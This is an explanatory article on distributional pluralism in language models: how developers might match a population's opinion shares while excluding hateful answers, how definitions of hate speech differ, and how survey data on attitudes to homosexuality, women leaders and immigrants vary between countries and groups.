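# Which opinions count as hateful and excludable: variation between countries and over time

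## What it means to match a population's opinions and leave some out

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask these models questions on which humans disagree, and developers have to decide how the models should answer. One proposal is that a model should give each answer as often as a stated human population does, such as the adults of one country. Researchers call this aim distributional pluralism, and the population to be matched is the model's reference population. Developers who pursue this aim tend to want an exception for hateful or prejudiced answers. Countries differ on which answers those are, and opinion within a country can change a lot in a few decades.

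Interviewers for the World Values Survey, which has run in many countries since 1981, ask respondents to rate how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). In an invented example, 70 per cent of adults in country A choose "never", 25 per cent choose something in between and 5 per cent choose "always", while in country B the shares are 10, 40 and 50 per cent. A model that matches the answers of country A's adults will reply "never justifiable" seven times out of ten.

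A developer may well regard the reply "never justifiable" as prejudiced, and some of the people who receive it will be gay. Yet if she removes it, the model no longer matches country A on the point where its adults agree most. Removing it in country B takes out only one reply in ten. She could keep the reply in A and remove it in B, but then the model would shield gay users from it only in the country where few people hold that view. Whether "never justifiable" on its own counts as hate speech depends on the definition. Any line she draws between the answers she keeps and those she removes is an exclusion boundary, and the removed answers form the excluded set.

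### How a model gives a distribution of answers

A survey respondent picks one answer, but a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used these probabilities to turn opinion polls into a test for models. They give the model a survey question with lettered options, read off the probability of each letter as the next token, ignore all other tokens and rescale the letters' probabilities to add to one. If a model puts 0.30 on A, 0.15 on B, 0.05 on C and the remaining half on other tokens, its opinion distribution is 60, 30 and 10 per cent.

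They leave the option of declining to answer out of this calculation and record it separately. A model that put nine tenths of its probability on refusing could still match the population well, because the match is computed from the remaining tenth. Anyone looking for excluded opinions therefore needs to check the refusal rate as well as the match.

One can also get a distribution by sampling many answers and counting them, or by asking the model to state the percentages. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field up to October 2026, that token probabilities, sampled answers and self-reported percentages are different quantities and that researchers should not substitute one for another. The difference matters here because a developer could allow a model to describe a view but forbid it to express that view. A model describes the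 view if it correctly states that 70 per cent of adults in country A choose "never", and expresses it if it replies "never" in 70 per cent of samples.

Wu and Bodhwani write distributional pluralism as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here x is the question, y is one possible answer, and g is the reference population. P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The left side is the probability that the model, M, gives answer y to question x when g is the population it should match. The right side is the share of the humans, H, in that population who give the same answer. If x is the question about homosexuality, y is "never justifiable" and g is the adults of country A, the right side is 0.70. The model meets the aim if its probability for that answer is near 0.70 and its probability for every other answer is also near the human share. The human share is an estimate, because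 surveys question only a sample of the population and their results vary with the wording, the translation and the year.

How close two distributions of opinion must be to count as a match depends on how distance is measured. Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of probability, weighted by how far it moves, that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. It suits survey scales because it treats a shift from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" as a smaller error than a shift to "not at all".

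### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to deal with disagreement, one of which is matching how often a population holds each opinion. Most later work has kept the paper's names for the three.

Overton pluralism is the aim of covering all the reasonable answers to a question, usually within one reply. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. If a user asked such a model about homosexuality, it would set out the main positions people take, whether 70 per cent or 10 per cent of the population held each one.

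Steerable pluralism is the aim of having a model faithfully adopt a stated view on request. A user might ask for the answer that follows from a particular church's teaching or from a liberal theory of rights, and the model succeeds if its reply follows from that view. Wu and Bodhwani stress that a change in the output is not enough, because a model can respond strongly to the name of a group and still produce a stereotype of it.

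A model can succeed at one of these aims and fail at another. A reply that lists every position even-handedly satisfies the Overton aim but doesn't show how common each one is. A model that matches country A's opinions perfectly will give only the majority's answer in most single replies. Wu and Bodhwani note that an exclusion boundary shortens the list of viewpoints under Overton pluralism, puts certain requests off limits under steerable pluralism, and takes probability away from the excluded opinions under distributional pluralism. The last is the hardest to reconcile with its aim, because distributional pluralism tries to match the proportions of opinion in a population, and exclusion changes those proportions.

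### From measuring opinions to matching them

Matching a population's opinions began as a way of inspecting models. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel polls, together with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups within it. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on the questions. The opinions of all 60 groups were closer to those of the US population as a whole than any model's were. OpenAI's newest model in the test, trained on human feedback, typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single option, while real respondents were divided.

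The same paper contains an early warning against treating a closer match as a better model. Santurkar and colleagues note that agreement with some groups may be undesirable, and give matching racist views as an example. They offered OpinionQA as a probe for understanding models and cautioned developers against optimising for it blindly.

OpinionQA covers only the United States. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, which draws its questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes Survey. It compares a model's answers with those of each country's respondents, which makes the comparison between countries A and B possible in practice. Here too, the models tended to concentrate their probability on a few options, while human answers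 were spread out.

By 2024 Sorensen and colleagues were arguing that for some uses developers should try to match a population's opinions more closely, not just measure the gap. They also found that the usual fine-tuning often widens the gap. They used GlobalOpinionQA to measure the distance between a model's distribution of answers and that of survey respondents, with zero meaning the two are identical. For a mid-sized Llama 2 model, the distance from US respondents rose from 0.37 before fine-tuning to 0.53 after it, and from Japanese respondents from 0.40 to 0.55. At the time they knew of no training method designed specifically to match how common each opinion is in a population.

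That gap has since closed. Several of the methods in Wu and Bodhwani's survey train directly on the answer shares of countries or subgroups, and a single researcher can now do this. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small open model from Meta, with about one billion parameters, on OpinionQA. In one item, respondents rated how high a priority the federal government should give to increasing education spending. 53.8 per cent called it a top priority, 34.0 per cent important but not top, and 8.2 per cent a lower priority, while 3.9 per cent said it should not be done. Training penalises the model for departing from those shares. On questions that Jo had held back, the average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 afterwards.

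This training objective treats an opinion about school budgets the same way as an opinion about a minority. If 3.9 per cent of respondents choose an answer, the objective moves the model towards giving that answer 3.9 per cent of the time, whatever it is. A developer who wants to exclude some opinions has to add a separate step, with a rule for deciding which ones.

### Who decides what is reasonable

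Sorensen and colleagues saw the need for a rule about which opinions to exclude but left most of it open. They concede that a model which matches a population will produce common opinions often, even harmful ones, and suggest that a "window of reasonableness", borrowed from Overton pluralism, might reduce the problem. For steerable pluralism, they say that developers may want to disallow some attributes, such as hate speech, but admit that the choice could be subjective or arbitrary. Their recommendations leave the proper limits of customisation to further normative discussion.

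The window's edges are hard to locate. On their definition, an answer is reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. They propose polling people and setting a minimum level of support. With the invented figures, a threshold of 15 per cent would remove "never justifiable" in country B, where one adult in ten chooses it, but keep it in country A, where seven in ten do. In country A it would remove "always justifiable" instead. A popularity test filters out rare opinions, whether or not they are hateful, and works least well against a prejudice that is widespread.

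Sorensen and colleagues do allow for "top-down restrictions", such as safety rules, in addition to public support. A restriction like this would exclude the majority view in country A, but someone has to write it and justify it by something other than the poll it overrides. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, ask what counts as reasonable, and for whom. They argue that surveys record opinions formed under unequal conditions, so a faithful copy can reproduce existing exclusions, and that a pluralistic system still needs explicit limits grounded in safety and rights. A developer who accepts this argument still has to decide whether "never justifiable" falls inside or outside those limits.

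Wu and Bodhwani do not settle that either, but they say that once the line is drawn, researchers should report what they constrain, who defines the constraint, and whether the rule suppresses some populations more than others. For the question about homosexuality, researchers would have to say whether the rule covers only the model's own answers or also factual statements about how many people hold the view. They might name the company, a government or a panel of residents as the body that defines the rule. The same rule can suppress populations very unevenly. A ban on "never justifiable" removes the answer of 70 per cent of adults in country A and of 10 per cent in country B.

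An overall score can easily miss the loss of a minority opinion. Wu and Bodhwani give an invented case in which respondents split 70, 20 and 10 per cent between three answers and a model predicts 70, 30 and 0. The score looks good because only a tenth of the probability is misplaced, but an answer chosen by one respondent in ten has disappeared. National figures can also hide errors within groups. If two equally large groups make up a country and choose an answer at rates of 80 and 20 per cent, a model that reverses those rates matches the national figure exactly but misrepresents both groups. A report on suppression therefore needs to examine groups within a country, such as older or more religious respondents, whose answers a rule may remove most often.

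### Holding, barring and outlawing a view

Someone arguing for excluding an opinion can easily confuse how many people hold it, how many would bar it from public expression, and whether a law bars it. The formula above uses only the number who hold it, which is also all that the World Values Survey question on homosexuality measures.

People can disagree with a view without wanting it silenced. Political scientists call the willingness to let others publicly express a view one dislikes "political tolerance", and they need separate survey questions to measure it. In country B, 90 per cent of adults do not choose "never justifiable", but perhaps only 20 per cent of them would stop a speaker from saying it. A developer would therefore be wrong to cite the 90 per cent as public support for removing that answer.

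Excluding the opinions that most people want barred can harm the group that the developer means to protect. In country A, most people might want to keep the answer that homosexuality is "always justifiable" out of public life. Following their wishes would then remove the accepting answer and leave the condemning one, making gay users worse off than if nothing were excluded.

Germany punishes Holocaust denial and the United States does not, but these laws don't show how many people in either country deny the Holocaust or want denial to be a crime. A legislature may keep a ban that most citizens would now drop, or allow people to express a view that most would ban. A developer has to obey any ban that applies to its model's output, whatever the polls show, but the fact that a view is legal does not oblige a company to build a model that states it.

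## Prejudiced attitudes, offensive opinions and hate speech

A developer who wants to remove "hateful or prejudiced" answers may have three different things in mind. A prejudiced attitude is a person's negative disposition towards people because of the group they belong to. A man who distrusts women in power has such an attitude even if he never mentions it. An offensive opinion is a claim that many hearers find insulting or repugnant, such as "women are unfit to govern". A novelist can give that claim to a character, and a debater can argue for it, without believing it. Hate speech is an act with a target, a manner and a setting. Someone attacks, demeans or incites against people because of a protected characteristic, which is a trait, such as race, religion or sex, that people may not be attacked for under a given rule.

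Prejudiced attitudes, offensive opinions and hate speech can each occur without the others. A politician who has nothing against women can abuse a rival for being a woman because the crowd enjoys it. A survey respondent can be deeply prejudiced and show it only in an anonymous questionnaire.

Hate speech is an act, so the words alone don't determine whether it has taken place. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) makes this argument about "toxic" speech, an umbrella term for hateful, abusive and offensive language. A slur can be an insult from an outsider, a sign of solidarity between members of a group, or a quotation in an appeal against a moderator's decision. The paper assesses a message together with its context and audience, and calls the event toxic if the audience perceives a breach of its own norms and suffers stress because of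 it. By this definition, an obscene message in Chinese is not toxic if the recipient can't read Chinese.

The test gives an awkward result for prejudices that most people share. If a speaker tells a room of like-minded men that women are unfit to govern, nobody present perceives a breach of a norm or feels any stress. The remark counts as toxic only if someone decides that the audience includes women outside the room. Berezin and colleagues ask users of their framework to declare which norms count, but don't say which to choose.

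### The parts of a definition

Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, collected 20 definitions of hate speech. Thirteen came from research, three from social media companies, two from official documents and two from chatbots. They broke the definitions down into 14 elements and treat four of these as essential:

- **Form of communication:** the text, speech, image or video that carries the message.
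- **Target:** the group or individual the message is directed at.
- **Problematic content:** the negative part, such as an insult, a threat or an expression of contempt.
- **Addressed attribute:** the characteristic, real or supposed, for which the target comes under attack.

Melis and colleagues' definition of hate speech requires all of these elements. Without a form of communication, there is at most an attitude. Without a target, a sentence can be crude, as when someone swears about cauliflower, but it attacks nobody. Without problematic content, it is ordinary communication about people. If only the attribute is missing, the result is offensive language. Melis and colleagues give the example of calling a named politician the dumbest in the United States. If the speaker adds that she is dumb because she is a woman, the remark includes the attribute and meets their definition of hate speech.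 Some words combine several elements. A racial slur, for example, picks out the target, expresses contempt and identifies the attribute.

The other ten elements add detail or adjust the scope. They include exceptions, likely consequences, hate expressed indirectly through irony or stereotype, and a list of protected characteristics. Melis and colleagues advise against defining hate speech by such a list, because the groups a society protects vary with its culture, laws and sensitivities. They prefer the term "inherent characteristics" for what a group's members share, but someone still has to decide whether being a refugee, a communist or poor is an inherent characteristic.

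The lists in their collection differ a good deal. YouTube's includes veterans and immigration status, and one research definition from 2021 includes political opinion and social status. The European Commission's code of conduct with internet companies, as the collection reproduces it, covers race, colour, religion, descent and national or ethnic origin, but not sex or sexual orientation. HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate speech detectors, presents its definition as reflecting a broad international legal consensus, but its main examples are British, American and European laws.

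Melis and colleagues also tested whether the choice of definition changes what a language model labels as hate speech. They gave three small open models 3,901 texts from each of three datasets and asked them to label each text 1 for hate speech or 0 otherwise. Some prompts contained no definition, and others contained definitions assembled from different elements.

The effect of providing a definition of hate speech depended on the model. On HateCheck, Llama 3 scored 84.8 out of 100 without a definition and at most 80.1 with one, on a measure that balances missed hate speech against false alarms. Flan-T5 improved from 72.2 to 76.3 with its best definition. Melis and colleagues suspect that HateCheck may have been in Llama 3's training data. If so, Llama 3's score without a definition is too high.

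Single clauses in the definition changed the errors more predictably. Without a definition, the third model, Mistral, mislabelled 35 per cent of the harmless HateCheck sentences that resemble hate speech. A definition that exempted attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions cut this to 23 per cent, but raised the share of indirectly phrased hate speech that Mistral missed from 19 per cent to over a quarter. Replacing the exemption with a clause on implicit hate speech lowered that share to 16 per cent. A developer who uses a model to decide which opinions to exclude can therefore change the results by editing one sentence of the prompt.

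None of the definitions stopped the models from confusing the use of hateful words with their mention. On average across the prompts, Llama 3 applied the label "hate speech" to 94 per cent of sentences that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. A filter with this fault would remove criticism of prejudice along with the prejudice. Larger models may do better, but Melis and colleagues lacked the computing power to test them.

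### The United Nations' working definition

The United Nations' 2019 Strategy and Plan of Action on Hate Speech uses a working definition that covers communication in speech, writing or behaviour that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person or group because of who they are. It lists religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender and "other identity factor". Sexual orientation is not named, so whether the definition covers remarks about gay people depends on how one interprets that last phrase.

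This definition is broad, since pejorative language is enough and the speaker need not feel hatred or call for violence. The United Nations web page *Understanding hate speech* explains that this is not a legal definition and that international human rights law contains no universal one. States are still debating how the concept fits with freedom of opinion and expression, non-discrimination and equality.

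The UN's 2020 guidance on applying the strategy sorts hate speech into three levels of severity. The most severe is incitement to genocide, or to discrimination, hostility or violence, which international law requires states to prohibit, although countries apply different legal tests for incitement. The middle level is speech that states may restrict under strict conditions. The lowest is offensive or shocking expression that the law should not restrict. A remark can therefore meet the UN's definition of hate speech and still be lawful. A developer who excludes everything that meets the definition would remove opinions that the UN does not want states to ban.

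### Hateful and offensive in research datasets

Many researchers who build hate speech detectors label hate speech separately from language that is merely offensive. For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues gathered about 25,000 tweets containing words that internet users had reported as hate speech. At least three paid coders labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. The researchers defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group or is meant to derogate, humiliate or insult its members. They told coders to consider context, because an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hateful.

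A majority of coders labelled 5 per cent of the tweets hate speech, 76 per cent offensive and about 17 per cent neither. Many of the offensive tweets quoted rap lyrics or used slurs in everyday conversation. Some of the hateful ones contained no slur, such as a tweet calling everyone but Anglo-Saxon Protestants "foreign filth" with no right to live in the United States. A list of banned words would wrongly flag many of the offensive tweets as hate speech and miss hateful tweets that contain no slurs.

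The coders also tended to label racist and homophobic words as hate speech and sexist words as only offensive, although the definition made no such distinction. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to social bias. A filter trained on these labels would protect women less than one that followed the written definition.

*HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same three-way division to a random sample of tweets from 21 September 2022, with 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. A tweet counts as hateful if it promotes violence or directly attacks, abuses or threatens people because of a perceived characteristic. Insults, threats and swearing not based on such a characteristic count as offensive. On average, 0.7 per cent of tweets were hateful. Offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones in every language and country, by 2.5 to 1 in French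 and 19 to 1 in Portuguese.

With proportions like these, a detector that confuses the two categories will mostly flag offensive content rather than hate speech. Tonneau and colleagues took the best available detector for each language and country and looked at the 50 tweets it rated most hateful. On average, about a third were only offensive.

Their definition also counts political groups as targets, so the tweet "Greens are vermin" is classed as hateful. Political hate makes up 66 per cent of the hate speech they found in German. Without political groups in the definition, the hateful share of German tweets would fall from 1.0 per cent to roughly 0.3 per cent. Comparisons between countries can therefore depend on which groups a definition counts as targets, which the headline figures do not show.

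### Six statements about women

The table below applies four definitions to six statements about women. Tonneau and colleagues give "I hate women" as an example of a hateful tweet. The other statements are invented. "Unclear" means the wording supports either reading.

| Statement | Category | United Nations | EU code | Tonneau and colleagues | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A respondent ticks "agree" beside "men make better political leaders than women do" | Sign of a prejudiced attitude | Unclear | No | No | No |
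| A columnist writes that women are too emotional to govern | Offensive opinion | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| A campaigner calmly demands that women lose the vote | Offensive opinion | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| A user calls women in politics by a sexist slur | Offensive opinion or hate speech | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |
| A user posts "I hate women" | Hate speech | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
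| A user urges others to beat women who stand for office | Hate speech | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The EU code does not cover even the call for violence, because sex is not among its grounds. Other laws and company rules may well cover it. It is unclear whether the slur counts as hate speech under the 2017 definition, because its wording includes insults to a group, but the coders usually labelled such language as offensive rather than hateful.

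The campaigner's demand contains no insult or threat, so a rule against direct attacks could allow it while banning the slur. Yet women would lose far more from the demand, if it succeeded, than from the slur. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, avoid this result by defining hate speech as a "discursive act of discrimination", meaning speech that helps to deny people equal opportunities and rights. Their definition plausibly includes the campaigner and perhaps the columnist, however polite they are.

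### Why a rule about speech does not settle a survey answer

The ticked box is the hardest case for someone matching a population's opinions, because survey data consist of such ticks. It seems to contain all four essential elements. The answer is in writing, concerns women, ranks them below men, and does so because of their sex. One of the longer definitions that Melis and colleagues assembled also lists "statements of inferiority" as problematic content.

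But each of their definitions also requires the content to convey malevolent intentions, and ticking "agree" is weak evidence of those. The respondent is answering a researcher's question in confidence, with wording she did not choose. She may think that women lack ability, or that parties in her country give men more experience of office, and she may be a woman herself. Her answer may reveal prejudice, but giving it doesn't attack anyone. A developer whose rule says "exclude hate speech" therefore still doesn't know whether to exclude the answer. Excluding it would require a rule about opinions or attitudes, and a separate reason for that rule.

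One reason is that a machine can do harm by repeating mild prejudice to many people. A survey respondent's answer reaches one research team. If 40 per cent of a population agree that men make better leaders, and a million people ask a model that matches that population, it will tell about 400,000 of them that men do. Some will be girls wondering whether to go into politics. Hartmann and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that subtle hate speech can damage people as much as explicit hate speech. Their own experiments tested whether five commercial moderation services detect such speech, and did not measure the effect of a chatbot repeating a mildly prejudiced survey answer.

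The harm is plausible, but that doesn't make the tick hate speech. It gives the developer a different reason for exclusion, which depends on how people use the model. A researcher who samples a model's answers to estimate the obstacles facing female candidates needs the prejudiced answers in their true proportion, and removing them would hide what she is studying. For the girl asking a chatbot, the developer could have the model report that 40 per cent agree instead of expressing agreement in four out of ten answers.

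A rule that excludes opinions based on harm also needs a threshold, because many ordinary opinions about religion, abortion or immigration would hurt somebody if a machine repeated them 400,000 times. The developer has to decide how much harm, and to whom, justifies removing an answer that a large part of the population gives, and definitions of hate speech were not written for that decision.

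## How attitudes to homosexuality, women's roles and outsiders differ between countries

The World Values Survey is the main source for comparing how many people in each country hold opinions a developer might want to exclude. The shares vary widely between countries. A country where few people object to one group may have many who object to another, and changing the question can change how countries rank.

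### How the World Values Survey works

Research teams in each country run the survey in rounds called waves. Wave 7 covers 2017 to 2022. A sister project, the European Values Study, asked many of the same questions in Europe. The *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, a German social science archive, combines the two and contains 156,658 interviews from 92 countries and territories. According to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*, wave 8 began in January 2024 and should run until 2026. European teams started later, and the first began interviews in December 2025, according to the European Values Study's *Survey 2026*. Comparisons across all continents therefore still use wave 7.

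Each national team draws a sample meant to represent the country's adults. The World Values Survey sets an effective sample size of 1,200 for countries with more than two million people and 1,000 for smaller ones, meaning that the sample should be as precise as a simple random sample of that size. With 1,200 respondents, chance can move a share near 50 per cent by about three points in either direction, so small gaps between countries in the middle of a ranking may be due to chance.

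Respondents rate how justifiable homosexuality is from 1 to 10. They also receive a list of groups and name any they would not like to have as neighbours. The list includes people of a different race, immigrants or foreign workers, homosexuals, drug addicts and heavy drinkers. Its wording dates from the 1980s and 1990s, and researchers have kept it to compare survey waves.

To measure attitudes to women, interviewers read out statements such as "On the whole, men make better political leaders than women do". EMERGE, a database of survey measures at the University of California San Diego, lists four possible answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". There is no middle option, so an undecided respondent has to lean one way or decline to answer. Another statement is that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce.

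### Ten countries compared

The table below shows the percentage of respondents giving each answer in ten countries. The neighbour figures come from King's College London's *Love thy neighbour* (2023). The "justifiable" figures cover answers from 8 to 10 and come from King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023). The "not justifiable" figures cover answers from 1 to 3 and come from *Justifiability of homosexuality* by Equaldex, a website that tracks laws and opinion on gay and transgender people. Equaldex's "justifiable" figures for these ten countries are within three points of the King's College figures.

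| Country | Homosexuality not justifiable | Homosexuality justifiable | Would not want homosexual neighbours | Would not want immigrant neighbours | Would not want neighbours of another race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10 | 63 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Germany | 13 | 67 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Australia | 15 | 60 | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| Japan | 15 | 44 | 27 | 30 | 15 |
| Brazil | 33 | 26 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Greece | 38 | 21 | 33 | 26 | 24 |
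| Mexico | 43 | 20 | 23 | 14 | 11 |
| Morocco | 68 | 6 | 80 | 23 | 14 |
| Indonesia | 91 | 2 | 74 | 17 | 9 |
| Nigeria | 94 | 2 | 89 | 13 | 16 |

Equaldex's "not justifiable" group covers answers 1 to 3, so it is wider than "never justifiable", which is answer 1 alone. In Ecuador, 40 per cent of respondents chose 1, according to *World Values Survey* (2023) in the data catalogue of the International Household Survey Network (IHSN). Equaldex puts 53 per cent in the "not justifiable" group, so about a quarter of that group chose 2 or 3. Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025) uses a still wider category, answers 1 to 4. A developer who wants to exclude only the "never justifiable" view would overestimate how much she is removing if she relied on the Equaldex or Our World in Data figures.

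The countries rank differently depending on the group. Nigerians are the most likely of the ten to reject homosexual neighbours, but only 13 per cent object to immigrants, compared with 30 per cent of Japanese and 26 per cent of Greeks. Indonesians are less than half as likely as Greeks to object to neighbours of another race. In Japan, slightly more people reject immigrants than reject homosexuals.

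People can disapprove of homosexuality without avoiding gay people. A third of Brazilians call homosexuality unjustifiable, but only 7 per cent would object to a homosexual neighbour, so the first figure probably overstates hostility towards gay people.

Sweden comes closest to being tolerant, with 2 per cent of people objecting to homosexual neighbours, 3 per cent to immigrants and 1 per cent to people of another race. But King's College London reports that 70 per cent of Swedes would not want to live next to drug addicts. Few people would call that objection hateful, although it has the same form as the others. The neighbour question measures whom people want to avoid, so a developer still has to decide which kinds of avoidance count as prejudice.

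### Women as political leaders

Views on women in politics vary about as widely. In IHSN's data, the share of respondents who agree or agree strongly that men make better political leaders is 8 per cent in Germany, 16 per cent in the United States, 23 per cent in Taiwan, 50 per cent in the Maldives, 58 per cent in both Tunisia and Malaysia, and 81 per cent in Egypt.

These are raw counts of the people interviewed and, according to the catalogue, should not be read as statistics for the whole population. Published survey results usually weight respondents to correct for groups that the sample over-represents. The two can differ by several points. In IHSN's data for Cyprus, 43 per cent of respondents named homosexuals as unwanted neighbours, while Equaldex reports 39 per cent. An error of that size would hardly affect the contrast between Germany and Egypt, but it could reverse the order of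 Tunisia and Malaysia.

A country's attitudes to women are a poor guide to its attitudes to homosexuality. Tunisians and Malaysians are equally likely to think men make better leaders, but according to Equaldex, 94 per cent of Tunisians call homosexuality unjustifiable, compared with 56 per cent of Malaysians. In the Maldives, 96 per cent call it unjustifiable, although a smaller share of people there than in Malaysia think men make better leaders.

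The United Nations Development Programme builds its Gender Social Norms Index from World Values Survey answers about women, including answers about women as leaders and women's right to jobs when jobs are scarce. The index measures how common various biases against women are and how many people hold at least one of them. The share of people with at least one bias is convenient for ranking countries, but it doesn't show which biases are common in each country, so a developer deciding which opinions to exclude has to look at the answers to each question. The index also can't serve as an independent check on the survey, because it uses the same interviews.

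### A different question gives a different order

Poushter and Kent (2020), in *The Global Divide on Homosexuality Persists*, reported a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Between May and October 2019, interviewers asked 38,426 people in 34 countries whether society should accept homosexuality. Sweden had the highest share in favour of acceptance, at 94 per cent, followed by the Netherlands at 92. Nigeria had the lowest, at 7 per cent, below Indonesia and Tunisia at 9. Majorities in 16 of the countries favoured acceptance.

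Pew's survey has the same extremes as the World Values Survey, but the two differ widely on some countries in between. In Pew's survey, 73 per cent of Filipinos and 72 per cent of Americans favoured acceptance of homosexuality. On the World Values Survey's 10-point scale, King's College London found that 44 per cent of Americans rated homosexuality as justifiable, but only 19 per cent of Filipinos. The gap between the surveys is also large for South Korea, where 44 per cent favoured acceptance but 3 per cent called homosexuality justifiable.

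The two questions measure different judgements. A devout Catholic in Manila may believe that homosexual acts are wrong and that society should accept gay people. A model trained on answers to Pew's question would classify the Philippines as broadly accepting and one trained on answers to the 10-point scale would not, though both would match the answers people gave.

### Differences within countries

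National figures can hide divisions as wide as those between countries. Poushter and Kent found that 44 per cent of South Koreans wanted society to accept homosexuality, but the share was 79 per cent among people under 30 and 23 per cent among those aged 50 and over. In Japan, the figures for these two age groups were 92 and 56 per cent. Younger adults were more accepting in 22 of the 34 countries surveyed.

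In 25 countries, people who called religion very important in their lives were less accepting of homosexuality than everyone else. Among Israelis, 22 per cent of this group favoured acceptance, compared with 62 per cent of others. Among Americans, the shares were 57 and 86 per cent. People of different faiths can have similar views. In Nigeria, 6 per cent of Christians and 8 per cent of Muslims favoured acceptance.

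People with more education were also more accepting in most of the countries. In Greece, 72 per cent of those who had studied beyond secondary school favoured acceptance, compared with 42 per cent of those who had not. Women were more accepting than men in 12 countries, while in the other 22 the difference was not statistically significant.

The effect of age on attitudes to homosexuality differs between countries. In the United Kingdom, King's College London found that between 67 and 73 per cent of each age group under 65 called homosexuality justifiable, compared with 50 per cent of people aged 65 and over. The share was also higher in England, at 65 per cent, than in Northern Ireland, where it was 49 per cent, close to the figure for France.

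A developer who chooses "British adults" or "South Korean adults" as the reference population is combining age groups with different views. If she removed the answer that society should not accept homosexuality, she would exclude a view held by most South Koreans over 50 but few young ones.

### What explains the differences

Wealth is the best-documented explanation for the differences between countries. Poushter and Kent found a correlation of 0.71 between acceptance of homosexuality and gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which means that differences in wealth account statistically for roughly half of the variation between the 34 countries. Acceptance was among the highest in Sweden, the Netherlands and Germany, where GDP per person exceeds 50,000 dollars, and below 20 per cent in Nigeria, Kenya and Ukraine, where GDP per person is under 10,000 dollars.

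Wealth leaves half of the variation between countries unexplained, and there are large exceptions. Russia is richer per person than Brazil, yet 14 per cent of Russians favour acceptance of homosexuality, compared with 67 per cent of Brazilians. Filipinos are far poorer than South Koreans and much more accepting. A correlation at one point in time also can't show that becoming richer changes people's minds, because rich countries also tend to be more educated and less religious.

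Comparisons within countries, which hold many national conditions constant, support religiosity as an explanation for attitudes to homosexuality. But it explains less of the gap between countries than one might expect. Among Swedes who call religion very important, 73 per cent favour accepting homosexuality, compared with only 51 per cent of South Koreans and 31 per cent of Lithuanians who do not call religion very important. Something about living in Sweden evidently matters besides how religious a person is.

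The effect of democracy is harder to separate from the other factors, because most of the rich countries in these surveys are democracies. Democracy alone is not enough to make a country tolerant. Japan and South Korea are both rich democracies, yet 27 per cent of Japanese and 80 per cent of South Koreans would not want homosexual neighbours. To estimate democracy's separate effect, researchers would need to compare countries with similar wealth and religion, and there are few of these.

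Poushter and Kent report wealth, religion, education and politics separately, so their figures show which characteristics are associated with acceptance of homosexuality, but not how much each contributes once the others are taken into account. An explanation of attitudes to homosexuality may also fail to explain attitudes to outsiders. Japan, for example, is richer than Nigeria but has more than twice as many people who object to immigrants, so wealth doesn't explain that difference.

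### How far the answers can be trusted

Translation is a source of error. The World Values Survey requires each national team to translate the questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15 per cent of the population. This rule can leave out many people in a country with many languages. According to GESIS, the 2023 interviews in India took place only in Hindi, although hundreds of millions of Indians have another first language.

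Even when a survey question is translated correctly, it can mean different things in different countries. "People of a different race" suggests familiar neighbours to someone in São Paulo, but perhaps a hypothetical stranger to someone in a Polish village. Pew's researchers chose the word "homosexuality" because it translates easily, though they acknowledge that some people now consider it dated.

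Only the ends of the 10-point scale have labels, so a respondent who picks 5 may mean "in some circumstances", "I have no view" or "I would rather not say". People in one country may also avoid the ends of the scale more than people in another, even when they hold the same opinions.

Equaldex puts similar shares of Argentines and Uruguayans in the "not justifiable" group, 22 and 24 per cent, but 49 per cent of Uruguayans chose 8 or higher, against 26 per cent of Argentines. Argentines may be more hesitant, or they may just use the top of the scale less. Answers to other questions give some support to the second explanation, since only 9 per cent of Argentines would object to a homosexual neighbour and 76 per cent told Pew that society should accept homosexuality.

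Respondents may also hide their views. Nigeria punishes same-sex relationships with prison, so a Nigerian who accepts homosexuality has reason to be careful about telling an interviewer, while a prejudiced Swede may not want to look prejudiced. If both gave the locally approved answer, surveys would exaggerate the difference in attitudes between the two countries.

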